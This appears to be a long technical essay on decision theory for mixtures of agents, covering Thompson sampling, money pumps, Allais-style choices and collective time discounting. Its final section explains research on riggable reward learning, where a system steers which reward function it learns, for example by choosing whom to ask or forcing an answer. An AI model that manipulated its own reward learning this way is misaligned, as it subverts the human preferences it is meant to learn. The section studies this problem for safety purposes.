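Correct beliefs don't guarantee sensible actions. Suppose, for example, that a system makes two moves, each left or right. Component 1 gets 10 if both moves are left, component 2 gets 10 if both are right, and neither gets anything if the moves differ. The weights start equal and the system observes nothing between the moves, so the weights are still equal at the second move if the system doesn't update on its own first move.

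| | Both left | Both right | One of each | Each component expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, kept for both moves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| New draw for each move | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Redrawing is Pareto-dominated, because both components would do better if the system drew once and kept the result. It is also dynamically inconsistent. If the system draws component 1 first, the best plan is to go left twice. If it then draws component 2, it abandons that plan and goes right. (After a move to the left, component 2 can't win and so has no reason to prefer either direction. A tiny payment for each move to the right would give it one, and would barely change the numbers.)

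The loss grows quickly with the number of consecutive moves needed for a reward. Ortega and Braun describe two possible environments. One gives a reward after k moves of type A in a row, the other after k moves of type B in a row. A wrong move sends the system back to the start. Until the system makes k identical moves in a row, it learns nothing about which environment it is in, so it keeps choosing between A and B by a coin toss. This takes about 2ᵏ moves. A maximizer would try k moves of one type straight away. If k is 10, the system takes about 1,000 moves and the maximizer takes 10.

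A trader can also profit from the redrawing within a single conversation. Suppose component 1 values contract A at $5 more than contract B, and component 2 has the opposite preference. The trader keeps offering to swap whichever contract the system holds for the other one, for $1 each time. At each offer, the system has an even chance of drawing the component that prefers the other contract. After 20 offers, there is a 98 per cent chance that it has paid for at least six swaps. Six or more swaps leave both components worse off than at the start, whichever contract the system ends up holding. This isn't a sure loss, because the system might draw the same component every time.

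A component that took the later draws into account would not pay for a swap that the other component would probably undo. But in a policy mixture, each component acts as it would if it made every decision alone. It would then keep the new contract, so it pays for the swap.

If the system drew one component and kept it throughout, a utility function that depends on the draw could describe its behavior. Redrawing rules this out, because a system that redraws can move left and then right, which neither component would do. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), which sets out the same method, says that the method "differs fundamentally" from choosing the best policy for a given utility function.

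Component 1 goes left because it expects to control the second move too, so it is too optimistic about what happens next. Douglas and colleagues describe a network that is too pessimistic, in a game where a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds win, starting with a heart wins with probability 1/2 whatever comes later, and any other sequence loses. The network learns to predict players who pick at random, and then has to play like a winner. Two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few players who started with a diamond happened to pick two more. The network therefore starts with a heart with probability 2/3, although after a diamond it would pick two more and win for certain. It chooses its first move as if a random player would make the later ones, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

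Retraining the network on its own winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, and another round makes them 2:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in finite problems where the system either wins or loses, repeating this leads to an optimal policy if the system starts with some chance of taking every action. Training can therefore turn a policy mixture into a maximizer, though by then it no longer acts as a mixture of the original players.

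### A safe option that no component wants

The components in the left-right example had different goals, but a policy mixture can also do badly when all its components share a utility function and disagree only about the facts.

Suppose the two-box example also has a safe option worth 0.5, while the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it, since 1 is better than 0.5. The mixture imitates the experts but has no information about which box that is, so it opens one at random and gets 0 on average. A maximizer that gives each box a 1/2 probability of holding the prize values either box at 0, so it takes the safe option.

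Each component expects a utility of 0 from the mixture and 0.5 from the safe option, so the mixture is Pareto-dominated here too. Intervening doesn't help. The system then correctly believes that the box it picked has an even chance of containing a frog, but it opens the box anyway. Keeping the same draw across decisions doesn't help either, because there is only one decision.

Evidence reduces the loss but doesn't remove it until the system is certain. If box 1 has a posterior weight of 0.9, the maximizer opens it and gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. The mixture opens box 1 with probability 0.9 and box 2 with probability 0.1, so it averages 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64.

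The mixture also never pays for information. If someone offered to reveal the location for 0.2, the maximizer would accept and end up with 0.8. Each expert would decline because it is already certain of the location, so the mixture would decline too.

### The reply from Thompson sampling

Despite these drawbacks, researchers often use this method, called Thompson sampling, on purpose. It dates from 1933. The system draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, observes the result, updates its weights and draws again. Ortega and colleagues point out that a system that imitates informed experts and treats its own actions as interventions does the same thing.

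The case for Thompson sampling rests mainly on its long-run results. Suppose the prize stays in the same box for ten rounds, and the safe option gives 0.5 each time. The mixture gets 0 on average in the first round. That round reveals where the prize is, so the mixture gets 1 in each of the other nine. Its average total is 9, compared with 5 from always taking the safe option. Opening a random box is a mistake in a single round, but with more than two rounds to play, a maximizer that looked ahead would also open a box first to learn where the prize is.

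This works only if what the system learns stays useful. If someone hides the prize again before every round, the mixture gets 0 on average each time, however long it plays.

Ortega and Braun prove that, with finitely many components, the system's choices converge to those of the right component under two conditions. First, the evidence for and against each component must not fluctuate too much. Second, if two components can't be told apart while the system follows the right one's policy, they must eventually recommend the same actions, a condition called consistency. This long-run defense applies to disagreements about facts, but components with the same beliefs and different goals violate consistency because they predict the same observations. No observation can show whether left or right is the better goal, so in that example each component would still expect only 2.5 per game, however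 many games the system played.

Thompson sampling also takes little computation. Ortega and Braun tested it against Gittins indices on slot machines with ten levers, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. Gittins indices take into account how much the system can learn from each lever. The two methods did about equally well in the long run, but Gittins indices did significantly better in the early rounds. Calculating the indices took several hours, whereas Thompson sampling needed no advance calculation.

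### How long to keep a draw

Conditioning would solve the problem with the two moves, because a move to the left would reduce component 2's weight to 0 and the system would go left again. But the same mechanism kept the imitator on the wrong lever. Under conditioning, the weights both represent the system's beliefs and keep it on the course it has started. Having started on a course can be a good reason to continue, but it isn't evidence about the world, so a system that uses one set of weights for both purposes must give up either coherent behavior or correct beliefs.

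It can avoid this choice by storing the drawn component separately from the weights. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) studies a system that works in episodes of a fixed length. At the start of each episode, the system draws one model of its environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior on what it observed and draws again.

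Osband and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy from the beginning. With S possible states, A possible actions, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, the expected regret is at most a constant times

τ·S·√(A·T·log(S·A·T))

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound grows with the square root of T. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per step.

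The proof uses the fact that, given the evidence at the start of an episode, the drawn model and the true one have the same probability distribution. On average, then, the best policy for the drawn model earns as much reward in that model as the best policy for the true model earns in reality. So the system loses reward, on average, only to the extent that its policy does worse in reality than in the drawn model, and that gap shrinks as the system learns. These averages assume that the true model comes from the distribution the system starts with. Osband and colleagues note that the method does not maximize expected reward or directly approximate the policy that does.

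*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares the two schedules on a line of states where short excursions are useless. A system that makes a new draw at every step moves at random until it reaches one of the ends, while one that draws once per episode learns how the environment works in a single episode. The advantage of drawing once per episode can become arbitrarily large as the line gets longer.

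Many tasks don't divide into episodes. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that posterior sampling then has to impose artificial ones. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues keep each draw long enough that any reward after that counts for very little. They prove that the system's expected future reward then approaches the best it could get, provided the true environment is in the countable, possibly infinite, set it considers. To show that the regret per step also goes to zero, they have to assume the system can recover from its mistakes.

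Keeping a draw can also lower the payoff. Suppose the two-box game lasts ten rounds and the prize stays where it is. A system that keeps one expert throughout gets 10 if the expert is right and −10 if the expert is wrong, since an expert who is certain about box 1 keeps opening it. That averages 0, compared with 9 for a system that redraws every round. In the left-and-right example, redrawing did worse, with 2.5 against 5. A system could get the better result in both examples by keeping its component until an observation rules it out. It would still open a box in the single-round game with the safe option, because neither expert would choose that option.

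## Weights that change with context

A utility mixture with fixed weights and shared beliefs maximizes the same weighted sum in every choice, so it satisfies independence. If the weights depend on the framing of the choice, the mixture maximizes different sums under different framings and can violate independence, even though each component satisfies it.

### A sure 3,000 and a longer shot

For example, suppose a mixture has a cautious and a bold component, and both assign utility 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting $4,000. The cautious component assigns 0.9 to $3,000, while the bold one assigns 0.7. The mixture first chooses between $3,000 for certain and $4,000 with probability 0.8. It then chooses between $3,000 with probability 0.25 and $4,000 with probability 0.2, so both probabilities are a quarter of what they were.

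| | $3,000, certain | $4,000, chance 0.8 | $3,000, chance 0.25 | $4,000, chance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious component | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| Bold component | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Mixture, caution weight 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.215 | 0.2 |
| Mixture, caution weight 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.185 | 0.2 |

The cautious component picks the $3,000 both times, and the bold one picks the $4,000 both times. A mixture with fixed weights also makes the same pick both times, choosing the $3,000 if the caution weight is above 0.5 and the $4,000 if it is below.

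Now suppose the caution weight is 0.8 when a certain sum is on offer and 0.2 when both options are long shots. The mixture takes the certain $3,000, because 0.86 is more than 0.8, and then takes the less likely $4,000, because 0.2 is more than 0.185. If nothing has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, the first choice requires $3,000 to have a utility above 0.8, and the second requires it to be below 0.8. Allais's examples have the same pattern. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people choices with these amounts, and most chose as this mixture does.

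A program that predicts the text of the two financial writers could have weights like these. If the cautious writer often discusses guaranteed sums and the bold one often discusses long odds, the wording of an offer changes the program's estimate of who is writing.

### The same choices in sequence

The second choice can also be presented in two stages. A spinner ends the game with probability 0.75, and the player gets nothing. Otherwise the player faces the first choice, between $3,000 for certain and $4,000 with probability 0.8. Before the spin, the chance of winning is 0.25 for the $3,000 option and 0.2 for the $4,000 option.

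Suppose the mixture holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if it gets through. Before the spin, a trader offers to replace it, for $10, with a ticket that gives a 0.8 chance of $4,000 if the mixture gets through. Both tickets are unlikely to pay, so the caution weight is 0.2 and the mixture accepts. If it gets through, the trader offers to swap the tickets back for another $10. The $3,000 is now certain, so the caution weight is 0.8 and the mixture accepts again.

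| | Without the trades | With the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner ends the game | $0 | −$10 |
| Mixture gets through | $3,000 | $2,980 |

The mixture loses money either way, like Carlsmith's agent with the puppies and the mud.

A mixture that foresaw the second swap would refuse the first. The trader could then give it the $4,000 ticket for free, together with a right to switch to the $3,000 after the spin. Before the spin, the mixture prefers to keep the $4,000 ticket but foresees that it will switch, so it pays the trader $10 to cancel the right. It could have kept the same ticket for free by not using the right, just as Gustafsson's academic could have kept contract A without paying the dean.

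Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits Howard Raiffa with first splitting an Allais problem into stages this way in 1968. With Allais's 100 tickets, the first stage determines whether the person holds one of the 66 that pay the same under both options. If not, the person chooses between a certain $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, whatever those 66 tickets would have paid. A person who looks only at the remaining options will make the same choice in both problems, and so will break one of the two plans.

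### When the change is evidence

Changing weights aren't a problem in themselves. Suppose an assistant acts for a new client and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the client is cautious. A bank will offer the client the same choice between $3,000 and the 0.8 chance of $4,000, but only if the client passes a credit check. Every cautious client passes, and one bold client in sixteen does.

The chance of passing is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.25, the same as the spinner's chance of letting the player through. Bayes' rule raises the caution weight to 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 if the client passes and lowers it to 0 if the client fails. The expected weight after the check is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, which equals the weight before it, as it must for a true posterior.

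If the bank wants an answer in advance, the assistant should value the $3,000 at the weights it will have if the client passes, because most clients who pass are cautious. The average utility of $3,000 at those weights is 0.86 and the chance of passing is 0.25, so the plan to take the $3,000 is worth 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215, compared with 0.2 for the $4,000 gamble. The assistant therefore plans to take the $3,000, still wants to when the time comes, and declines the first swap a trader offers. If it used today's weights instead, it would value the $3,000 plan at 0.25 × 0.74 = 0.185, plan to take the gamble, and change its mind once the client passed. Multiplying those two averages is correct only if passing has nothing to do with the kind of client.

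In general, if each possible event e leads to new weights w₁(e) and w₂(e), the value of a plan is

Σ P(e)·[w₁(e)·EU₁(plan after e) + w₂(e)·EU₂(plan after e)]

where P(e) is the mixture's own probability for the event. When the weights are posteriors, P(e)·w₁(e) equals w₁·P₁(e), the starting weight times the probability that component 1 gives to the event. The whole sum is then w₁·EU₁(plan) + w₂·EU₂(plan), with each component using its own beliefs. This is the formula that Critch and Russell's robot used to divide the cake. Here the link between the facts and the goal is real, because the check does reveal something about the client.

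Valuing plans at future weights would also protect the mixture from the trader with the spinner. The mixture would expect a caution weight of 0.8 after the spin, value the $3,000 ticket at 0.215 and refuse the first swap. But if its weights depend on the wording, the trader can still exploit it by describing the ticket in two ways. The mixture values "a 0.25 chance of $3,000" at 0.185, because it sounds like a long shot, and "a 0.25 chance of getting through to a certain $3,000" at 0.215. The $4,000 ticket falls between these, at 0.2. So the mixture pays a fee to exchange the $3,000 ticket under its first description for the $4,000 ticket, then pays a second fee to get the original ticket back under its second description.

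Redescribing a choice in this way can change what people choose, too. When Kahneman and Tversky described the long shots as a two-stage game and asked people to choose before the first stage, most picked the 3,000.

Nobody can force a sure loss on the assistant this way, because it has a utility function over money and the kind of client, a hidden variable that stays the same throughout. It has no utility function over money alone. It also values a 0.25 chance of $3,000 at 0.185 if the chance comes from a spinner and at 0.215 if it comes from the credit check, but these are different prospects, since only the check depends on the client.

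The two choices alone can't show whether a system's weights follow evidence or wording, because a system that fails at the first stage has nothing left to choose. One could find out by letting a system that fails choose between the certain $3,000 and the gamble. After failing, the assistant knows that its client is bold, so it takes the gamble. A mixture whose weights follow the wording takes the $3,000 because it is described as certain.

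Another sign is whether the system can predict the direction of the change. The mixture with the spinner can predict before the spin that, if it gets through, it will read an offer of a guaranteed $3,000. The spinner is unrelated to who wrote the financial column, and the trader wrote both offers, so reading the second one shouldn't change the weights. A program that treats the offer as a passage from the column is applying Bayes' rule to text that isn't evidence about who wrote the column.

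### Keeping to the plan anyway

Perhaps a mixture could let its weights change but still stick to its plans. Lotito explains this option with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but once addicted, they will prefer to continue. A myopic person starts, planning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned, despite wanting to continue. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this last approach, called resolute choice, in 1990.

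A resolute mixture pays $10 for the $4,000 ticket and turns down the second swap. It has bought a ticket it preferred, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. In effect, it fixes the caution weight at 0.2 until the game ends.

But the assistant shouldn't always stick to its plan. If it had planned on the gamble and then learned that its client had passed the credit check, it would be wrong to go ahead with the gamble. Lotito's definition of dynamic consistency allows for this, since it requires an agent to carry out its plans only if it has learned nothing new. A resolute mixture therefore has to distinguish changes in its weights caused by evidence from those caused by wording. But if it can do that, it could ignore the wording in the first place and wouldn't need to be resolute.

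Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defended agents that violate independence in a different way. Hammond had argued that an agent must maximize expected utility if it always carries out its plans and ignores the past when choosing. Machina rejected the second condition, arguing that an agent whose preferences are about whole lotteries should still take into account the risks it has already run.

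After getting past the spinner, Machina's agent still counts the 0.75 chance of nothing that it faced there, rather than treating the remaining choice as a new game. It therefore compares 0.185 with 0.2 and keeps the $4,000 ticket. A resolute agent would also keep the ticket, but against its preference at that point, whereas Machina's agent prefers to keep it.

This defense requires a stable ranking of whole lotteries. It could apply to a mixture whose weights depend on the overall chances, such as a caution weight of 0.8 for lotteries that are certain to pay something and 0.2 for all others. Redescribing a ticket wouldn't affect this mixture, because the overall chances stay the same. If the mixture also takes into account every risk it has run, each trade it accepts improves the whole lottery according to its own ranking, so no series of trades can leave it certainly worse off, even though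 no utility function over ordinary outcomes describes it.

This protection against the trader requires the mixture to keep a permanent record of its past. Two such mixtures with the same money and the same options may choose differently because one of them faced a spinner an hour ago. If the record of that spin is lost, the trader can start again.

It is also hard to say why the choices of a mixture of expected-utility maximizers should depend on past risks. Epstein and Segal's planner had a reason not to toss the coin again for the kidney, since the losing patient had already had a fair chance. Here, neither component would choose differently because of a risk that is over, so the mixture would be acting on an attitude to risk that neither has. Machina's argument shows that an agent can violate independence without being open to a money pump, but not why this mixture should do so.

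### Averaging patient and impatient components

Time can have the same effect as the spinner. Suppose one component discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day, so a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much to it as the same reward today. The other component's factor is 0.5. They have equal weights and assign the same value to each reward on the day it arrives.

The mixture can have a reward of 10 today or 14 tomorrow. The patient component values the later reward at 12.6 and would wait. The impatient one values it at 7 and would take the 10. The mixture values it at 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so it takes the 10. Delaying both rewards by five days wouldn't change either component's choice, because each component's values for the two rewards would fall in the same proportion.

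If the choice is between 10 in five days and 14 in six, the mixture's values are

10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 = 3.11

14 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 = 3.83

so it plans to wait for the 14. But if the weights go back to being equal every day, then on day five it compares 10 with 9.8 again and takes the 10.

A trader can exploit this without a spinner. If the mixture starts with a promise of 10 on day five, it will pay 0.1 today to exchange it for a promise of 14 on day six. On day five it will pay another 0.1 to swap back.

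The plan changes because the impatient component gives almost no weight to anything five days away, so the patient component determines the choice. The mixture discounts the first day by a factor of 0.70, the second by 0.76 and the sixth by 0.88, and the factor keeps rising toward 0.9. Economists call this pattern of impatience about today and increasing patience about later dates present bias.

Jackson and Yariv (2011; final version 2015) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities is present-biased whenever the members discount differently but, as here, value each day's reward alike. Across a population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward in t days is worth on average 1/(1 + t) of its value today. This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula that psychologists and economists use to describe human impatience.

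They also prove a more general result. Suppose a group respects every unanimous preference of its members, and its utility function is smooth and time-consistent. If the members discount differently, the group must follow one member's preferences alone. Voting doesn't help, because majority preferences over streams of rewards form cycles unless the available streams are very restricted. Jackson and Yariv's earlier abstract for *Collective Time Preferences* concluded that a single decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. If that were right, no utility mixture of patient and impatient components could stick to its plans.

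### Weights that carry forward

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this conclusion depends on what "time-consistent" means. They separate three properties:

- *Stationarity* is about choices made on one day. If a group prefers 14 tomorrow to 10 today, it must also prefer 14 in six days to 10 in five.
- *Time invariance* requires the group to rank future rewards in the same way on every day, counting the delay from that day.
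- *Time consistency* requires that if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The average of the two components isn't stationary, since it takes 10 today over 14 tomorrow but prefers the 14 when both are delayed by five days. It can therefore be time-invariant or time-consistent, but not both. Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge in a footnote that their definition is close to keeping to a plan when the group evaluates rewards the same way in each period. A mixture doesn't have to meet that condition.

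To see how, let w₁ and w₂ be today's weights. Today, a reward that arrives t days after tomorrow has a weight of

w₁·0.9·0.9ᵗ + w₂·0.5·0.5ᵗ

Tomorrow, with new weights v₁ and v₂, the same reward will have weight v₁·0.9ᵗ + v₂·0.5ᵗ. Today's and tomorrow's rankings agree if v₁ and v₂ are in the ratio of 0.9·w₁ to 0.5·w₂. Keeping the rankings consistent therefore requires multiplying each component's weight by its discount factor every day, then rescaling both weights to add up to 1.

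After five days, equal weights become 0.95 and 0.05. The mixture then values a reward of 14 one day later at 14 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 12.3, so it waits as planned. It still has a single utility function over dated rewards, the weighted sum it started with. The date belongs in the description of these outcomes because both components value a reward less the later it arrives.

Millner and Heal prove that weights of this form are sufficient for time consistency. They also claimed that these weights are necessary if at least two members discount differently. Ma (2023), in a correction with the same title, shows that this necessity claim can fail, but that it holds if every member has a different discount factor. A weighted sum for the mixture of 0.9 and 0.5 is therefore time-consistent only with weights of this form.

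The drawback is that the impatient component soon has almost no influence. After ten days its weight is only 0.3 per cent, although its preference for that day's reward over later ones is as strong as ever. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A time-consistent planner gives each of them half and never changes the split. A time-invariant planner also starts with equal shares, but ten years later, when Ada has spent most of hers, it takes some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to think this unfair to Bertha.

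Their defense relies on counting what Ada has already enjoyed. If each twin's welfare is the total since the inheritance, constant weights on these totals lead to the same choices as weights that carry forward. If only the future counts, Ada's weight does shrink. The twins' choices can't show which description of their welfare is right, because each twin would choose the same way under both.

The argument is less convincing when the people making the decisions change over time. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a country finds an oil deposit that will last for generations, and in each period the citizens then alive decide how much to extract. Some citizens care much more about future generations than others. Each generation decides by its own views and has no reason to give weight to its grandparents' preferences. Millner and Heal think time invariance is a more realistic assumption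 here, but they don't claim it is a better moral principle.

A mixture that keeps one record across conversations is more like the twins, while one that starts every conversation with the same weights is more like the generations. A trader can exploit the latter by making the first offer in one conversation and the second offer in another.

The experimental evidence fits either view. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose rewards for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But each planner made one-off choices, such as between 105 in the first period and 160 in the second, and between 105 in the second and 160 in the third. Millner and Heal object that this tests stationarity rather than time consistency. To test time consistency,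 an experimenter would have to let a planner choose, give the group its first reward, and then ask the planner to choose again among what remained.

A 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues provides some support for carried-forward weights. The study strongly rejected a single discount factor for the whole household. A model whose weights shifted over time as time consistency requires did considerably better.

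### Unknown hazard rates

Jackson and Yariv mention a parallel between time and uncertainty, in which periods correspond to states of the world and discount factors to probabilities. The parallel also explains the weights that carry forward, because multiplying each weight by its discount factor (0.9 or 0.5) and rescaling is Bayes' rule with the discount factor in place of the probability of what happened.

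In a model by the biologist Peter Sozou, the discount factors really are probabilities. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a reward that may disappear before it arrives, as when a borrower defaults or another animal raids a food store. The hazard rate is the chance of this per unit of time. If it is constant and known, the value of the reward falls by the same proportion every day. But if it is constant and unknown, one has to average over the possible rates. When the probability density of a rate λ is (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), the average chance that the reward survives for a time t is

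∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting again, from a single agent that maximizes expected utility and is merely unsure about a fact.

With k = 1 and time measured in days, a reward has a 1/3 chance of lasting two days and a 1/4 chance of lasting three. A reward of 10 in two days is therefore worth 3.33 and a reward of 14 in three days is worth 3.5, so the agent plans to wait for the 14. If the rewards are still there after two days, that is evidence of a low hazard rate. The chance that the 14 lasts one more day is now (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4, which makes it worth 10.5, so the agent still waits. An agent that started again with the original probabilities would ignore two days of evidence about the same promise, value the 14 at 7, and take the 10. The original probabilities could be right for a new promise from a different borrower.

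Dasgupta and Maskin conclude in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model can't explain why people put things off. In their example, taken from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, people choose in February between seven hours of work on a tax return on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Most would pick April 1 but want to postpone as that date gets closer. In Sozou's model, each week that passes without the task being eliminated, for example by Congress repealing the tax laws, makes it less likely to be eliminated later, so people should become more determined to do it on April 1.

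Dasgupta and Maskin's model produces a change of mind that benefits the agent. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a more distant blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. The bird starts by waiting for the blackberries. As time passes and nothing ripens, an early crop becomes less likely. This lowers the value of waiting for the blackberries more than that of waiting for the raspberries, and eventually the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. It switches because it has learned that the berries didn't ripen early, and its preferences are the same as before, although someone who saw only the switch might think it had become impatient.

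## Weights the system can influence

A robot that asks people what they want influences its own weights by choosing whom to ask and whether to ask. The assistant with the new client did well to evaluate its plans using the weights it would have later, because its actions could not change what kind of client it had. If a system's actions help determine its weights, the same rule gives it a reason to shift weight toward whichever component is easiest to satisfy.

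Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a system that learns its reward function while acting on it. A reward function here assigns a number to each complete history. The learning process gives each candidate reward function a weight that depends on the history h, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

U(h) = w₁(h)·R₁(h) + w₂(h)·R₂(h)

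This system maximizes the same kind of sum as a utility mixture with fixed weights, but it can raise its score by changing the weights as well as by earning reward.

### Which parent to ask

In the main example, a child can't decide between banking and medicine, so it asks one parent and adopts the career that parent recommends. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Banking is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks, except that asking the mother subtracts 1 from both.

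| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor reward | 0 | 1 |
| What the child maximizes | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function, so a child with any fixed weights would ask him. This child asks the mother, because her answer puts all the weight on the banker reward.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call learning *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the weights come from the system's posterior probabilities for those facts:

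w₁(h) = Σ P(world | h)·P(R₁ | world)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if its parents agree on a career and the child just doesn't know which. Asking either parent then reveals the same fact. Like the robot that didn't know whether it was in Alice's house or Bob's, the child has one utility function with a fixed hidden variable, so it meets the second standard and is safe from a sure loss.

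A weaker condition is that learning is *unriggable*. From any point in the history, the expected final mixture of reward functions must be the same whatever policy the system follows from then on. With two reward functions, this means that

Σ P(h | history so far, policy)·w₁(h)

has the same value for every policy. The weights then form a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The credit check also left the expected caution weight where it was, but there the assistant had no choice about what to learn. Here the equality has to hold for every action the system could take. The child's learning fails this test, because the banker reward ends up with a weight of 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father.

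*Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, illustrates the condition with a coin that has landed out of sight and determines which of two reward functions is right. Looking at the coin moves the weight on heads from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, but the expected weight is still 1/2, the same as if the system hadn't looked. Turning the coin to heads makes the weight 1 for certain. An unriggable process rules out turning the coin but still lets the system choose how much to learn.

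Some rules that sound careful are riggable. The same post imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI has to ask a random guard at once and treat the answer as true, it may well learn the wrong thing, but it can't choose what it learns. If it must first work out which guard is truthful, it can rig the result. For example, if it expects the truthful guard to say "cake" but finds death easier to provide, it can put off asking forever or force the guard to say "death".

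Learning can also be unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The banker reward then has an expected weight of 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would put all the weight on the banker reward after asking the mother, and all of it on the doctor reward after asking the father. For these weights to reflect a fact about the world, the chosen reward would have to be right in every world the child might be in. This world fits both answers, so both rewards would have to be right in it, which is impossible. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that uninfluenceable learning requires the system's choice to have no effect on the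 reward function in any individual case, while unriggable learning requires only that it have no effect on average.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this balance is fragile. Suppose the child reads its mother's diary and now thinks she will say "banker" with probability 0.8. Asking her has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking the father, so the child would accept a loss of up to 2.7 under both reward functions to ask her. In the post's uninfluenceable version, a ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own answer. Reading the ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally, so the child would have no reason to favor either.

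### Giving up reward for certain

A plan *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other plan is sure to do better by every reward function the process might select. This is worse than being Pareto-dominated, which concerns only averages. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with unriggable learning never chooses such a plan.

To prove this, suppose every possible result of plan A scores higher than every possible result of plan B on both reward functions. For each reward function, pick a number between plan A's scores and plan B's. Average the two numbers for each plan, using the expected final weights under that plan. Plan A scores above its average and plan B scores below its own. If learning is unriggable, the expected weights are the same under both plans, so the averages are equal and A scores higher. In the child's case, the two numbers can be 9.5 and 0.5. But asking the mother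 puts all the weight on 9.5 and asking the father puts it all on 0.5, so the argument doesn't apply.

Riggable learning doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. If asking the mother carried no penalty, the child would lose nothing by asking her. However, Armstrong and colleagues show that for every riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, in a way that preserves their weighted averages and leaves the process unchanged, so that an optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. For the child, let the first reward function give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and let the second give −1 and 0. Asking the mother scores 1 by the first function and asking the father scores 0 by the second, so the child asks the mother, even though asking the father gives 1 more by both functions. For an unriggable process, no such replacement makes an optimal policy sacrifice reward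 with certainty.

### The same problem on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. From the starting point, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each step. Each function has a weight of 1/2 until the agent asks a parent.

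For comparison, a counterfactual agent treats whatever the mother would say as correct, whether or not it asks her.

| What the agents know about the answers | Standard agent's policy | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
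| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, on either answer | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know in advance what the mother will say. The standard agent still walks to her and back, taking five steps instead of one, because its weights change only after it hears her. Going straight to the money would score higher on both reward functions.

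In the second case, the standard agent doesn't ask either parent, although it knows that both would say "doctor". It would score 0.7 if it asked the father and fetched the stethoscope. If it takes the money without asking, the banker reward keeps its weight of 1/2, and the agent scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

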